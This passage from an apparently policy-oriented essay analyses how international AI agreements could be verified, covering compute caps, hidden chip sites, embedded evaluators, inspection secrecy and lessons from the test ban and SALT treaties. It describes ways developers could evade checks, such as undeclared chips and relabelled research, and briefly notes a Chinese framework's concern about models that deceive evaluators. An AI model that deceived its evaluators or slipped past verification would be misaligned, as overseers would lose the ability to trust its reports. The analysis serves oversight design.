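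Whether a hidden site matters depends on which limit it could break. The table shows roughly how long each site would take to complete a training run of a given size, assuming that an H100 can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that.

| Chips at the hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
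| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* sets a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site that is hard to tell from a hotel could exceed that in about a month. A state would need about 8,000 chips at one site to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, and a site that large is close to the size that satellites can usually find. Higher caps are therefore much easier to verify, but a cap has to fall over time as algorithms improve.

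A state that tried to hide a large site would have a better chance. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They consider only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

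### Comparing five duties

The table gives a rough rating of five duties, using the methods above.

| Duty | Evidence | Ease of checking | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document | Very easy | Whether the company follows it |
| Test before release | Release dates, test records | Fairly easy with inside access | Weak tests, use of the model inside the company |
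| Stay below a compute cap | Chip registers, satellites, computing logs | Fairly easy at large or declared sites | Small hidden sites, gains from better algorithms |
| Delay training | Computing logs, interviews with staff | Hard from outside, fairly easy from inside | Training on undeclared chips, smaller experiments |
| Limit automated AI research | Code, prompts, model outputs | Hard even from inside | Small experiments, work labelled as safety research |

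Anyone can quickly confirm that a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it requires inside access. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that recent laws in Europe, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, and that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

The duty in the opening case, to test for three months before release, is one of the better candidates for a staggered agreement. The release date is public, and an evaluator inside the company can record when testing began. The evaluator also has to judge whether the tests were serious, which is harder for an outsider to confirm.

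A training delay is easier to verify if the agreement gives a date. "No pretraining before 1 January" is clear, whereas "six weeks later than planned" depends on a private plan that the company could have changed. Monitors that measure power use and network traffic might help distinguish training from serving customers. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish, because a model's many attempts at a task look much like answers for customers.

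Research is the hardest activity to limit. Scher reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) nevertheless propose restricting both dangerous research and the scale of training, because capabilities could keep rising through better algorithms if only compute were capped.

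Secret researchers would have some trouble using their findings. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer needs a bigger cluster to learn which ideas work at scale. Scher suggests that inspectors review training runs on the large clusters they monitor and look for methods that nobody had before the agreement. A cheating developer could still make discoveries on eight hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it used those discoveries to train a large model on monitored chips.

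Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best means of finding covert projects. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can currently advance frontier AI. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know about a secret project and be able to report it. Staggering also makes whistleblowers less useful, because they have no breach to report if the research is still legal during a follower's grace period.

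### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could check several things that satellites cannot. They could see a developer's best internal model, which would make it harder for the developer to appear further behind than it is. They could also learn when a training run began, whether the company completed its tests, and whether researchers used a new model during a waiting period. Amodei would also have them report incidents and assess the training process as well as finished models.

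Anthropic has given METR its highest level of access but can still redact some of what METR publishes. How much an outsider can conclude from an audit depends on how much access the auditor has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels to standardise such conclusions, with level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models, and calls for oversight of the auditors themselves.

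Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, objects that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas the AI company invites the evaluators, gives them their badges and signs their contract. He also cites David Sacks's point that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

The power to appoint and dismiss evaluators probably matters more than who pays them. American national banks pay fees that fund their federal supervisor, but they cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. A public agency could similarly charge AI companies a fee and assign the evaluators itself. Under the present arrangement, an evaluator that reported an embarrassing breach would have to worry that the company might not invite it back.

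Rivals could also test each other's models, and would have a strong incentive to look for faults. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. That would have helped check the quality of safety testing, but a public model reveals little about what a developer is withholding.

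An agreement between countries would need evaluators whom both sides trust, and China has no obvious reason to rely on an American nonprofit. Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But Chinese rules do not give an independent evaluator continuing access while a company develops a model. A new Chinese framework lists models that improve themselves or deceive evaluators as risks, but it is only guidance. The United States would also have to trust the Chinese regulators' findings, unless China let outsiders join the inspections.

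### What the test ban and SALT left out

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Sinha explains that other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere from a distance, but not one underground. Seismometers did register large underground explosions, but they could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow in doubtful cases. Both continued testing underground for decades.

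The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I), signed in 1972, capped American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not cap the warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both sides added more warheads. According to Scher, arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own monitoring technology and forbade the other from interfering with it. An AI treaty could likewise forbid states from disguising a data centre's cooling equipment or power lines.

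Negotiators of AI agreements will probably also focus on what they can count, such as chips, megawatts and dates. Amodei has suggested SALT as the model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Sinha replies that such a limit requires a way to measure the rate of self-improvement, which nobody has built. He argues that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

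He is right about what outsiders can see. But nobody has to measure the rate to check a limit on inputs. An agreement could cap the computing time that a company spends on research, or make it wait sixty days before using a new model to develop the next one. An evaluator with access to the company's logs could check either rule. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Their claim is more plausible for rules like these than for a limit on the rate itself.

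Input limits may still fail to slow progress. According to Sinha, Amodei concedes that they may be "gameable". During a waiting period, a company could use a slightly older model or describe capabilities research as safety research. Better methods would also produce more progress per hour of computing. If research became twice as efficient, a cap that halved its computing time would not slow it. Negotiators would have to tighten the cap repeatedly, and each revision would reopen the argument about whose duties should begin first.

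Input limits are more practical among American companies that admit evaluators than between the United States and China, because neither government seems ready to let the other read its developers' logs. The Institute for Progress recommends using the new US–China dialogue to prepare ways to verify an agreement on automated research before either country needs one.

### Keeping secrets from an inspector

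An inspector who reads a leader's training code may learn what a follower wants to know. This is a particular problem for a leader-first agreement, because the leader may have to reveal its methods a year before the follower does. If the inspectors passed on what they learned, the follower could catch up faster and the leader would find its duty harder to sustain.

Automated review could reduce the exposure. Scher describes AI tools that would read a company's code and report only whether it broke a rule. The company would have to trust that the tool would not leak its secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that the tool had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Even a short report could show a rival that there was something worth stealing, for example by stating that the code contained a new training algorithm.

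Governments may also refuse to trust each other's hardware. *If you can't trust then verify* describes the Glass Perimeter, a system designed on the assumption that rivals will accept physical inspections but probably never a shared chip design. It sends data through an optical splitter, which divides a light signal so that two parties can receive the same data.

Rivals could develop such tools together without first showing each other their best models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) weighs cooperation against the risk of leaking sensitive information and identifies verification research as one of the more suitable areas. If the two sides built and attacked a test system together, each would also learn how easily the other could deceive it.

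Inspectors can count chips or record a release date while learning almost nothing about how a model works, but they may need to read code and prompts to enforce a limit on research. A leader could therefore accept chip registration and testing dates well before the follower's duty begins, and postpone any review of its research until the follower opens its laboratories to the same inspectors.
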